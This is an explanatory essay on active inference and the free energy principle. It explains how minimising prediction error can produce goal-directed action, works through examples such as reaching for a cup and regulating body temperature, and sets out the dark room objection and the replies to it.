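# Active inference as a model of goal-directed behaviour

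## Prediction, error and what it means to pursue a goal

Active inference is a theory of how brains perceive and act. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed it since the mid-2000s. According to the theory, perception and action share the objective of reducing the mismatch between the sensory input a system predicts and the input it receives. The system can do this by revising its predictions, or by changing its surroundings until the input fits them. The theory is relevant to the nature of goals because it contains no separate quantity for the system to maximise. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) argued that an agent can learn complicated adaptive behaviour without any notion of reward, value or utility.

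### Reaching for a cup

Active inference explains movement through predictions, whereas on a more familiar account the brain forms an intention and then works out commands for the muscles. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, gives the example of reaching for a cup of tea. The brain holds a belief that the hand will have a cup in it a few seconds from now. The hand is empty, so the belief doesn't match the sensory input. Either revising the belief or picking up the cup would remove the mismatch.

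Kulveit describes the step from belief to movement as working out which muscle positions are most likely along the way, given that the hand will hold the cup. This produces predictions about how the arm should feel as it moves. Reflexes then contract the muscles until the arm feels that way. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, accordingly treat motor commands as predictions of proprioceptive signals, which the nervous system uses to register the body's position.

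Parr and colleagues use "prediction" to mean a running estimate of what the senses should be registering now if the brain's model is right, so a prediction need not concern the future. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* points out that a "belief" is a probability distribution over something unknown, and not necessarily a belief in the cognitive sense. The theory can therefore assign the nervous system of the person at the desk beliefs about the tension in her forearm even if she has never thought about it.

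### The basic quantities

A generative model is a system's internal probabilistic account of how its sensory inputs arise, which it can use to predict them. For the cup, the inputs (o, for observations) include the pattern of light on the retina. Their causes (s, for hidden states) include the cup's distance, which the brain has to infer. The model has two parts. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state before the input arrives. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of each input given a particular hidden state. Their product is the joint probability, p(o,s).

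Prediction error is the difference between the input a system predicts and the input it receives. Surprise is a related but more general quantity, the negative logarithm of the probability that the generative model assigns to an input, or −ln p(o). An input with a probability of one has zero surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Surprise in this sense is not the feeling of being startled. It always depends on the model, so a fish stranded on a riverbank receives inputs of very high surprise, while a cat in the same place does not.

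A brain cannot easily calculate its own surprise. To find p(o) it would have to add up the probability of the input under every possible combination of hidden states, and Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, note that the number of calculations may grow exponentially with the number of states. Variational free energy, F, is a substitute that the system can compute:

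F = KL[q(s)||p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The symbols have these meanings:

- q(s) is the system's current estimate of the hidden states, a distribution that it can store and adjust.
- p(s|o) is the posterior, the distribution over hidden states that exact reasoning by Bayes' rule would yield after the input o.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln q(s) − ln p(s|o), with each hidden state weighted by q(s). It measures how far the estimate lies from the posterior.
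- −ln p(o) is the surprise of the input.

F is never less than surprise, because the divergence is never negative. The negative of the divergence is the average, under q, of the logarithm of p(s|o)/q(s). Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of p(s|o)/q(s) (Jensen's inequality). That second average is the sum of p(s|o) over the states to which q gives nonzero probability. The sum is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. The negative of the divergence is therefore also at most zero, which means the divergence cannot be negative. F equals surprise only when the estimate q(s) matches the posterior exactly.

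The system cannot use the formula in this form because it knows neither the posterior nor the surprise. But p(s|o) multiplied by p(o) is the joint probability p(o,s), so F is also the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s). Computing this version requires only the system's own estimate and generative model.

For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the cup being near and 0.2 to its being far. The image on the retina is small, which has a probability of 0.1 if the cup is near and 0.6 if it is far. The total probability of a small image is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, and its surprise is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the system keeps its prior as its estimate, F is about 1.94. The posterior is 0.4 for near and 0.6 for far, and once the estimate matches it, F drops to 1.61, the same value as the surprise. Revising the estimate further cannot lower F. Because surprise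 depends on the input, the system can then reduce F only by acting to get a different input.

Under simple assumptions the formula turns into arithmetic on prediction errors. Buckley and colleagues take the estimate to be a narrow bell curve around a best guess μ, and they let the noise in the senses and in the prior follow bell curves as well. Apart from terms that do not depend on μ, F then becomes approximately

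½ [π₁(o − g(μ))² + π₂(μ − m)²]

Here g(μ) is the input that the model predicts if μ is correct, and m is the value expected under the prior. The first bracket is the sensory prediction error, and the second is the gap between the best guess and the prior expectation. The weights π₁ and π₂ are precisions, or inverse variances, so errors count for more when a signal has little scatter. If the cup is expected at 40 centimetres under the prior but appears to be at 50, then with equal precisions F is lowest at a best guess of 45. If vision is four times as precise as the prior, the best guess is 48. In a dim room, with vision only a quarter as precise as the prior, it is 42.

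### From Helmholtz to Friston

The idea that perception involves inference goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. He held that people perceive by "unconscious inference" from sensory signals to their causes, and *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* traces Friston's principle to this idea. Helmholtz also introduced free energy into thermodynamics. He never connected the two ideas, as *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* recounts; Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues did so in the 1990s, in a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. The connection is mathematical, since variational free energy is an information-theoretic quantity defined over probability distributions and has nothing to do with heat or fuel.

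Predictive coding supplied a mechanism that a brain might use, in which higher stages of processing send predictions down and lower stages send back only the error. In the older account of vision, signals travel inwards from the eye and successive stages extract increasingly abstract features. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built an influential predictive coding model of the visual cortex in 1999, and Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, presents Friston's framework as an extension of it. Friston went further and explained action in terms of free energy too. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, applied Helmholtz's account of vision to the motor system. In their account, the motor cortex sends predictions down to the spinal cord much as higher visual areas send them to lower ones.

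Buckley and colleagues report that some historians of the theory trace it to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. There is a good case for this. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered a person who lifts a glass of water to the mouth. They wrote that the person selects a purpose, not a movement, and the muscles follow automatically. The paper does not, however, describe the purpose as a probability distribution.

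### Three claims of different strength

Writers on active inference often move between three claims that need separate support.

The most modest claim of active inference is that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs. Kulveit, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls this fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists.

A stronger claim, which Kulveit regards as more controversial, is that action serves the same objective as perception. This does not follow from the modest claim that the brain predicts its inputs. Optimal control theory, a rival account of movement, also holds that the brain has a predictive model. As Parr and colleagues explain, it adds an inverse model, which works out the commands that will achieve a given goal. A brain built that way would predict its inputs but keep its goals separate from those predictions, so evidence of prediction in the visual cortex does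 not distinguish between the two designs.

The most ambitious claim, the free energy principle, is that any system that persists can be described as minimising variational free energy. Friston and colleagues argued for a version of it in 2009, from the premise that an adaptive agent must keep to a limited repertoire of states. A fish that strays too far from water, for example, soon dies. An agent that keeps to few states has a low-entropy distribution over them (entropy measures how widely the probability is spread). Entropy is also the long-run average of surprise, so the agent must keep its average surprise low. Since it cannot calculate surprise, it must instead minimise free energy, which is a computable upper bound on surprise.

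Several steps in this argument rest on assumptions. Friston and colleagues treat the time that one agent spends with each sensory signal as equivalent to the distribution across many agents, and they rely on natural selection to ensure that the senses track the states that matter. The meaning of "surprise" also changes. Buckley and colleagues first introduce it as the improbability of an input in the organism's typical, habitable environment, and later as its improbability under the organism's own model. The two agree only if the model expects the conditions in which the organism can live. An animal with a bad enough model could die as a result of minimising its surprise. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest that evolution may have made it true. Kulveit wonders whether trying to explain everything this way is too ambitious, and critics dispute whether the principle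 has any empirical content.

### A definition of goal-directed behaviour

Testing whether a system that minimises prediction error pursues goals requires a definition of goal pursuit that does not refer to prediction error. A definition based on observable behaviour is enough. A system is goal-directed to the extent that it brings about a narrow set of states from many starting points and restores those states after a disturbance.

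The essay *The ground of optimization* gives nearly the same definition of what it calls an optimizing system. It names the narrow set the target configuration set and the wider range of starting points the basin of attraction. Each part of the definition excludes some systems. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water starts in the same states it ends in, so nothing moves from a wide set to a narrow one. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in a different orbit instead of returning. Billiard balls always come to rest, but moving one while they are rolling changes where they stop.

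A ball in a bowl passes the test because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after a push. *The ground of optimization* accepts that a ball in a valley passes too, but grades it as a weak case because the ball recovers from changes in its position and speed and little else. A barrier across the slope would stop it for good, whereas a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The essay also grades systems by how easily a tiny change can give them a different target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells would make it take the ball to another spot, while no comparably small change to the valley would redirect the ball.

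Rosenblueth and colleagues would not call the ball purposeful. They reserve purpose for active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and they require negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets both conditions. A clock fails both their test of purpose and the behavioural one, because its orderly movement is not directed at any final state and it does not correct itself if someone moves the hands.

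The thermostat does better than the ball. With its boiler, it can heat a room to 20 degrees from 5 or 15, and do so again after someone has opened a window. Turning the dial changes its target. Its abilities are still limited. A lamp placed beside the sensor will keep the boiler off while the rest of the room goes cold, and the thermostat cannot move the lamp.

A cat chasing a mouse reaches the same outcome from almost anywhere in the room, even when the mouse doubles back or a chair gets in the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues observe that the cat runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it. Prediction therefore lets a system cope with more disturbances, though a system can pursue a goal without it. Feedback can fail to reach the goal if its corrections overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum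 who continuously correct the movement of their hand as they bring a glass to the mouth, but the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

On this definition, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the lowest degree is easy to reach. Showing that a system which minimises prediction error behaves "as if it had goals" therefore establishes little unless one also knows which states it brings about and how much disturbance it can overcome on the way.

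The main rival definition, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is based on how an observer can best describe a system. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can apply the laws of physics to its physical makeup, assume that it will work as designed, or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the last the intentional stance, and defines a true believer as any system whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and extensively. In a common reading, an agent is anything an observer can describe most briefly by citing its goals.

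Dennett applies the stance very widely. In his example, a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough, and he finds the strategy somewhat useful even for clams and lightning. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes restricting it with a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many inputs, and only the goal unites these cases, because no single chemical or physiological mechanism covers just them. For a thermostat, one mechanism covers every case, so talking about its wishes doesn't simplify the observer's explanation. By that standard the cat is an agent and the thermostat is not, while the behavioural definition puts them on one scale, with the cat much further along.

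The two definitions will often pick out the same systems, but the behavioural one is more practical for active inference. The theory already describes its systems in terms of beliefs, so a test of whether such descriptions are useful would be too easy to pass. With the behavioural definition, an experimenter can disturb a system and see whether it returns to a certain set of states.

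## How acting on the world lowers prediction error

In active inference, a system revises its predictions and changes its input by the same procedure. At every moment, it adjusts its belief and its action slightly, in whichever direction lowers free energy. Precision affects both how far each one moves and whether the system ends up looking like an observer or like something with a goal.

### Two rules from one formula

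With variances in place of precisions, and leaving out constant terms, free energy for a single sensed quantity is

F = (s − μ)²/2σs² + (μ − η)²/2σp²

Here s is now the sensed value instead of the hidden states, μ is still the system's best guess, or belief, and η is the value expected under the prior. The variances of the senses and the prior are σs² and σp². The predicted input is set equal to the belief to keep the arithmetic simple.

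Perception changes μ. The system works out how F would change if μ moved slightly, and moves μ the other way:

dμ/dt = −∂F/∂μ = (s − μ)/σs² − (μ − η)/σp²

One term moves the belief towards the sensed value, s, and the other towards the prior expectation, η. The belief stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at the average of s and η weighted by their precisions.

Action follows the same recipe, applied to s:

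ds/dt = −∂F/∂s = −(s − μ)/σs²

Action moves the sensory input towards the current belief. The prior expectation η does not appear in this rule, so it can influence action only by keeping the belief different from the sensed value. If the belief moved all the way to the sensed value, there would be no prediction error left for action to reduce.

No animal sets its own input directly, of course. It contracts a muscle, and the input changes as a result. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, therefore write the rule for an action a, which in the one-quantity case becomes

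da/dt = −(∂s/∂a) × (s − μ)/σs²

The extra factor, ∂s/∂a, is how much the input changes when the action changes. It is zero for anything the system cannot affect, such as the weather, and the system can then reduce the error only by changing its belief. To reduce the error by acting, the system must already have some way of pushing in the right direction, which may not be obvious. For example, a boat turns right when the sailor moves the tiller left. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the scheme needs a suitable inverse model for this purpose.

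### A worked example with body temperature

In a hypothetical example, an animal's sensors register a body temperature of 34 degrees, its prior expectation is 37, and the sensory variance σs² is 1. If its belief starts at 37, free energy is 4.5. How far the belief then moves toward 34 depends on the prior variance σp².

| | Precise prior (σp² = 0.1) | Imprecise prior (σp² = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief settles at | 36.7 | 34.3 |
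| Free energy still left | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Initial push on action | 2.73 | 0.27 |

With the precise prior, the belief hardly changes. Revising it removes less than a tenth of the free energy, and only a change in the input can remove the rest, so the animal shivers or looks for somewhere warm. With the imprecise prior, the belief changes enough to remove most of the free energy. The animal in effect concludes that it is cold and has little reason to act.

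The same formula describes something close to a goal in one column and something close to an ordinary belief in the other, but the difference is one of degree. If nothing opposes the action, both animals eventually reach 37 degrees, because when s and μ are both free to move, F has only one minimum, at s = μ = η. The animal with the imprecise prior takes ten times as long to get there.

The difference between the two animals becomes permanent if their surroundings oppose the change in temperature. Suppose an animal that did nothing would stay at 34 degrees, and one that warms up is pulled back towards 34 with a force equal to the number of degrees it has gained. The animal with the precise prior then settles at about 35.4 degrees, and the other at 34.25. A prior expectation works as a goal to the extent that the system resists forces that push it away from the expected state.

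Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent that makes the two adjustments in sequence. Temperature varied with the agent's position, and its model contained a desired temperature of 4, but it started where the temperature was 20. For the first 25 units of time, the agent could only revise its belief. With equal confidence in its model and its senses, it settled on a temperature between the sensed and desired values. Once it was allowed to act, it moved until its sensors registered 4, and its belief changed to match. Free energy fell when the agent revised its belief and again when it moved. The second drop did not occur in a comparison run without action.

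### How a prediction moves a muscle

Reflex arcs turn predictions into movement. They are short pathways from a sensor through the spinal cord to a muscle. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches slightly. Sensors in the muscle called spindles signal the stretch to the spinal cord, where motor neurons make the muscle contract. The leg kicks, and the spindles return to their earlier state.

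Adams and colleagues propose that voluntary movement uses the same circuit as the knee-jerk reflex. In the reflex, a change in the muscle's length creates a mismatch with the prediction. In a voluntary movement, the brain creates the mismatch by sending down a new prediction before the muscle's length has changed. In both cases, the spinal cord registers the mismatch, and this prediction error acts as the motor command, causing the motor neurons to contract the muscle until the mismatch disappears.

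In active inference, the motor and visual systems differ mainly in how they handle prediction errors. An error in the visual system travels up to higher areas and corrects the prediction, whereas an error at the spinal cord can activate the muscle directly and leave the prediction unchanged.

A predicted posture also differs from a command in that it does not depend on the starting position. To reach a given spot, an arm needs its biceps if it starts straight and its triceps if it starts bent, but the predicted final posture is the same. Adams and colleagues cite experiments on monkeys in which electrical stimulation of one point in the motor cortex activated the biceps or the triceps depending on how far the arm was already bent. Half a second of stimulation moved the arm to the same location wherever it started. Critics object that such long stimulation is unnatural and overrides the cortex's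 normal output.

Even if one accepts the experiments, they don't favour active inference over other theories. The idea that the brain specifies where a limb should end up is decades older. On the servo hypothesis, which Adams and colleagues trace to Merton, descending signals set a desired muscle length and the stretch reflex brings the muscle to that length. The hypothesis failed because the reflex was too weak and because two classes of motor neuron turned out to fire together, whereas the hypothesis required them to fire in sequence. Its successor, threshold control theory, holds that the brain sets the threshold at which muscles start to respond. This theory would also lead one to expect an arm to reach the same place from different starting points, but it does not treat the threshold as a prediction.

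Researchers also disagree about how much of the control of movement reflexes can take over. *Predictions not commands* argues that turning a predicted muscle state into a contraction is a fairly well-defined problem that the spinal cord could solve. *Embodied skillful performance* replies that swapping commands for proprioceptive predictions "only apparently solves" the most troublesome part of older models. A hand can reach a cup along countless paths, with countless combinations of muscle activity, and something has to choose among them. This objection seems right about reflexes, which can enforce a predicted elbow angle but cannot work out which angle goes with holding the cup. Active inference assigns that job to the generative model, so the difficulty moves from the spinal cord to the brain.

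### Damping the senses in order to move

A problem for the reflex account is that, to start a movement, the brain has to keep predicting it while accurate sensory evidence shows that the arm is still. If the brain revised its prediction to fit that evidence, the mismatch at the spinal cord would vanish and the arm would stay where it is.

Brown and colleagues propose that the brain lowers the precision it assigns to sensory evidence during movement. They identify this with sensory attenuation, the well-documented dulling of sensations that people cause themselves. This dulling is why people find it almost impossible to tickle themselves. *Reframing the lived experience of persistent dizziness* gives another example: people do not see the world sweep past when they flick their eyes from one point to another.

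Suppose an elbow is at 90 degrees and the brain expects 60. If the evidence and the expectation are equally precise, the belief settles at 75, leaving a gap of 15 degrees for the reflex to close. If the brain cuts the precision of the evidence to a ninth of the expectation's, the belief settles at 63 and the gap grows to 27 degrees. If the brain attends closely to the arm, so that the evidence is nine times as precise as the expectation, the belief settles at 87. The gap is then only three degrees, so the arm barely moves.

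The damping helps only if it weakens the signals going up to the brain and leaves the reflex at full strength. The one-line formula for F does not allow this, because σs² divides the error in the rules for both action and perception. Cutting sensory precision to a ninth would widen the gap to 27 degrees, but it would also shrink the push on action from 15 to 3. Brown and colleagues sketch an anatomy that would allow the two to be separated, with the sensory errors in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the errors that drive movement in the spinal cord. They warn readers not to take the sketch too seriously.

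Brown and colleagues simulated a subject that can press with a force of its own, which it senses through both proprioception and touch, or feel an external force through touch alone. They gave it a prior belief that the cause of its own force would briefly rise, and varied a parameter that sets how far sensory precision falls as the force builds up. At a setting of 6, which produces strong attenuation, the subject moved as predicted. As they lowered the setting towards −4, movement faded away. At a setting of 2, where prior and sensory precision are in balance, they describe movement as profoundly suppressed in one passage and as about half its maximum in another, so the trend is more trustworthy than the result at any single setting.

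The same simulation reproduces a laboratory finding called the force-matching illusion. People feel a force on their skin and then try to match it, either by pressing on themselves directly or by using a robot that presses on them. They press harder when pressing directly, as though the sensation they produce themselves were weaker. The simulated subject made the same error over a range of forces.

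An older explanation is that the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the resulting touch, and that a well-predicted touch feels weak because it leaves little error. Brown and colleagues point to two results that this explains poorly. Touches also feel weaker when an experimenter applies them during a person's movement, or up to 400 milliseconds before it starts. The brain cannot predict these touches from the person's own motor command. Lowering the precision of the whole sensory channel would make all these touches feel weaker, including the ones people produce themselves.

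The close match with the human data is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on Brown and colleagues' assumption that people report the lower end of a 90 per cent confidence interval as the strength of a sensation. Attenuation widens the interval, so the reported strength drops. They admit that little experimental work directly addresses how uncertainty about a stimulus affects its perceived intensity.

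A subject could also start moving by making its prior beliefs much more precise, without attenuating its senses. Brown and colleagues simulated this and found that the force-matching illusion disappeared, but the simulated subject now inferred that something was pushing back against it. Prediction error drives reflexes, so the sensed force is always slightly less than the predicted force during a movement. If both are very precise, the subject explains the difference by inferring an opposing force. People with schizophrenia perform more accurately than others on the force-matching task, and some have the delusion that another person controls their actions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the same failure of attenuation underlies both. The simulation shows that this hypothesis is coherent but does not test it on patients.

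*Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* reports that attenuation arose in robots whose neural networks had learned to minimise free energy. This suggests that attenuation can be learned, so designers may not have to build it in.

### An agent that expects to move

In 2009 Friston and colleagues simulated an agent that moved only because it expected to be moving. As its generative model, they gave it the equations of the Lorenz attractor, which describe a point that loops through three-dimensional space, circling one centre and then another without ever repeating its path. The motion is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in position soon leads to a very different route.

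The world around the agent contained no such motion. Without action or an outside force, the agent's position decayed to zero and stayed there. Its generative model did not represent action either. The model predicted motion, and a separate rule adjusted the agent's action to reduce the sensory error.

Friston and colleagues made the expectation extremely precise. They set its log-precision at 16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0003, tiny compared with the predicted motion. Like the animal with the precise prior, the agent could not remove the error by accepting that it was standing still, so it had to travel along the attractor.

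They ran the simulation in three conditions:

- With no outside force, action alone drove the agent round the looping path.
- With a smooth outside force pushing it along one dimension, action countered the push and left the path essentially unchanged.
- With the same force but with action switched off, the agent wandered around the resting point of its environment.

The last condition is the most informative because the agent still had its expectations and registered the errors. Without action, it could not impose the expected motion on its surroundings, so the looping cannot have come from the environment or the outside force.

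The agent largely meets the behavioural definition of goal-directedness. Its target is a set of paths rather than a resting place, but the target is narrow because the attractor takes up very little of the available space. The outside push is the sort of disturbance the definition requires, and the agent clearly passes that part of the test. The evidence on starting points is less direct. The equations the agent expects to obey draw it towards the attractor from a wide region, so it should get there from most places, but the three runs were not a survey of starting positions. The agent also meets another criterion for goal-directedness, because different equations in its model would give it a different target in the same world.

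This competence is still narrow, because the agent could act directly on its own motion and had no need to plan. A car in the same paper faced a harder task. It had to park near the top of a hill that was too steep for its engine, so it first had to reverse up the opposite slope to gather momentum. A ball in a bowl cannot move away from its target in order to reach it, as the car did. After training had taught the car to expect to reach the parking spot, it got there even when a simulated wind pushed it about. Its action was nearly equal and opposite to the wind.

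Friston and colleagues then lowered the precision of the car's expectations in steps. At first, the car rocked back and forth cautiously until it had more momentum than it needed. At lower precision, it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped resisting gravity. Unlike the slow but persistent animal in the temperature example, the car abandoned its goal, because pushing weakly for longer could not get it up the hill.

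These simulations show that minimising prediction error is enough to produce goal-directed behaviour, but not that animals produce it this way. An ordinary controller could follow the same looping path if an engineer supplied the path as a target. In both cases the target comes from whoever builds the system, so the simulations do not explain where an animal's η comes from.

### Do beliefs and desires fit the world in opposite directions?

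In his interview with Kulveit, Filan raises an objection from the philosophy of mind. Beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, but a person whose desire doesn't match the world tries to change the world. A theory that treats both as predictions seems to erase this difference.

Filan imagines someone who strongly predicts that they will see their hand holding a cup, and who has a photograph of exactly that beside them. Turning to look at the photograph would make the visual input match the prediction, but this is plainly the wrong way to reduce the error, because the person is supposed to pick up the cup with their hand and use their eyes to check whether they have. Filan concludes that the brain must treat hands and eyes differently.

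Kulveit first replies that such a convincing picture rarely exists, and that a static one would not fit a person's model of the world. He adds that good fakes can fool people, who may come to feel, for example, that a rubber hand is their own. Filan is not satisfied, because he was asking how the system works rather than how often it encounters such pictures.

Kulveit's better answer is that the difference lies at the boundary of the body. He imagines muscles that cannot contract and only signal how contracted they are, while someone else moves the arm. The brain would learn to predict these signals as it predicts signals from the eye. If the muscles could also respond slightly, then a muscle at a contraction of 0.6 would tighten a little when the brain predicted 0.75. The more strongly the muscle responds, the more the prediction works as an instruction, though nothing inside the brain has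 to change. Filan agrees that the idea makes sense if the difference is at the boundary.

This explains well how one kind of signal can serve both purposes. In the formula, it means that ∂s/∂a is zero for a passive muscle and grows as the muscle begins to respond. It does not fully answer the objection, for two reasons.

The eyes have muscles too, so a person could also reduce the visual error by turning towards a photograph of the cup, just as the rule for action requires. The formula for F contains the sensed value s but no term for the cup itself. For the same reason, a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor can keep the boiler off in a cold room. *Active inference and speech motor control* notes that the predicted input from grasping a cup includes touch and proprioception as well as vision. The photograph would reduce only the visual error, and it would not fulfil the expectation of drinking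 tea a moment later. A system with a rich enough model therefore has reason to reach for the real cup, while one that predicted only a single image would not. The difference depends on what the model predicts and how precisely, rather than on where the muscles are.

The other reason is sensory attenuation. If Brown and colleagues are right, movement requires both responsive muscles and a brain that, at the right time, gives less weight to the evidence that the body is still. On this account, part of the difference between perceiving and acting lies deep in the brain, in the control of precision, although Kulveit says that the difference need not lie there.

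Active inference therefore retains direction of fit in a different form. A prediction behaves like a belief when evidence can shift it, and like a desire when the system holds it precisely enough to withstand the evidence and has some means of making it true. The theory replaces two kinds of mental state with one kind that varies along a scale, and it needs to explain what determines each prediction's place on that scale.

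If expectations and wishes lie on a scale, some states should be partly both. Kulveit accepts this and predicts from the theory that people should engage in some wishful thinking by default. Someone who badly hopes to meet a friend in a crowd, for example, should be quicker to mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. Kulveit suggests that many of the biases psychologists have catalogued arise because people blur what they want with what they expect. That is speculative, and wishful thinking has other possible explanations, such as the comfort it brings. To favour active inference over these explanations, an experiment would have to show that the bias rises and falls with precision.

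## What such a system seeks when no goal is built in

The looping agent and the hill-climbing car reached their targets because Friston and colleagues had given them precise expectations about where they would be. Without such expectations, free energy is still lower in some situations than in others. In the temperature example, if the prior is so imprecise that its term almost disappears, the belief can settle on whatever the sensors register, and a constant 12 degrees leaves no more error than a constant 37. Only changes the agent cannot predict leave any error. If the outdoor temperature varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the average squared error cannot fall below 9, whereas in a cellar at a steady 12 degrees it falls to zero. An agent with no built-in goal should therefore prefer the cellar, even if the cold there would eventually kill it.

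### The dark room argument

Critics have turned this consequence into an objection known as the dark room problem. Friston and colleagues recall that people who first hear of the theory invariably reply that they should close their eyes or find a dark room and stay there. In 2020 two psychologists, Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection. Its steps are these:

1. An agent acts only to minimise its surprise.
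2. The inputs in a dark, silent room where nothing happens have very low surprise.
3. An agent that can reach such a room should therefore go there and stay.
4. Animals and people do not do this, and after a few hours most people would find the room hard to bear.

If every step of the dark room argument holds, animals must want something besides low surprise. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related concerns, and at least two of them need separate answers. A critic may object that the theory predicts the wrong behaviour, or that it avoids this only because it can fit any behaviour.

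### Surprise relative to a model

The best-known reply denies that the room is unsurprising. It appears in Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a paper written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston distinguishes the entropy of the inputs themselves from their average surprise under the agent's model. The two are related by an identity:

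average surprise = entropy of the inputs + KL[actual inputs || model]

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies of its inputs. A dark room makes the entropy small but can make this mismatch large.

Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to light and 0.1 to darkness, which matches the frequencies outdoors. Its average surprise outdoors is about 0.33. In the dark room, every input is the same, so the entropy is zero. But each input has a surprise of −ln 0.1, or 2.30, so the animal should leave to reduce its surprise.

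The result reverses if the animal can learn. If its probabilities are based on ten remembered moments, nine light and one dark, and it then spends another ninety locked in the dark room, its probability of darkness rises to 0.91. Surprise in the room falls to 0.09, while the average outdoors would be 2.18, so the animal should stay. Friston's reply therefore works only for expectations that experience cannot change, or changes very slowly.

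Friston attributes such expectations to evolution. Natural selection shapes an animal's body and nervous system to fit its surroundings, and he uses the word "model" broadly enough to include them all. He points out that some animals have evolved to live in caves and would not find a dark room surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* accordingly calls the dark room problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. It adds, however, that explaining why an animal avoids dull places is different from explaining why it actively explores new ones.

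The reply rebuts the argument as stated, since low entropy does not guarantee low surprise. But it depends on the animal having expectations that it did not learn in its lifetime, so it does not apply to an agent without such expectations.

### Hunger and the long run

In an earlier reply, from 2009, Friston and colleagues accepted that a dark room is attractive, and wrote that retreating to one is "a nice description of going to bed". But they argued that nobody can stay there, because the world has no permanent resting place and the sleeper will eventually meet surprising states such as dehydration or low blood sugar.

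Sun and Firestone answer with the philosopher Colin Klein's point that hunger is easy to predict. A person lying in the dark could foresee getting hungrier and hungrier and then dying. Growing hunger produces prediction error only if the person keeps expecting to be fed, so this reply also depends on an expectation that persists despite the evidence.

When an environment keeps disturbing an agent in ways it cannot foresee, the agent cannot keep surprise low by doing nothing. It would then have a reason to act even without expectations about food or safety.

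*Curious Inferences*, a reply to Sun and Firestone by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, argues that agents minimise prediction error over the long run. Leaving the dark room raises error for a while, but what the agent learns outside lets it predict better later. Seth and colleagues formalise this with expected free energy, the score active inference agents use to rank policies. It includes a term that rewards expected information.

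Whether the agent should leave the dark room to learn about the outside depends on what it will have to predict later. If it could stay in the room for life, knowledge of the outside would never help it predict an input, so leaving would add error now without reducing it later. Leaving makes sense if the agent expects to be driven out, or if it already prefers outcomes that the room does not provide. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* argues that an agent without preferences reaches the minimum of free energy once its model fits the world, whatever that world is like. The paper's solution to the dark room problem combines expected free energy with the expectation of not spending long in the dark, which is natural for a human but perhaps not for a bat.

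In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone complain that "the long run" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also list behaviour with no obvious predictive benefit on any timescale, such as rereading a poem one knows by heart, or finally taking a long-wanted trip when terminally ill. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. They did not count this as a failure, because they regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

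### The charge that the replies explain nothing

If an agent leaves dark rooms because it predicts that it will not linger in them, any behaviour can be explained the same way. People would donate to charity, for example, because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this problem to a dispute from the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that people repeat whatever has been rewarded, and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves without any reward. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, which Chomsky said was either false or so broad that it was trivially true. Sun and Firestone think the same is true of explanations based on self-prediction.

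Thornton had raised a similar dilemma in the 2012 conversation. If an agent may interpret its inputs in any way, any behaviour can count as reducing surprise. If it may not interpret them at all, the hypothesis has content but implies that agents should shut out their senses. Friston accepted that "agents minimise surprise" is a tautology, like saying that surviving animals are the fit ones. He said the theory's content lies in the claim that agents do so by minimising free energy, which requires them to perceive. He also argued that each environment has a single best model, the one with the lowest average free energy. Clark doubted this, because many species share a wood, each adapted to it in its own way.

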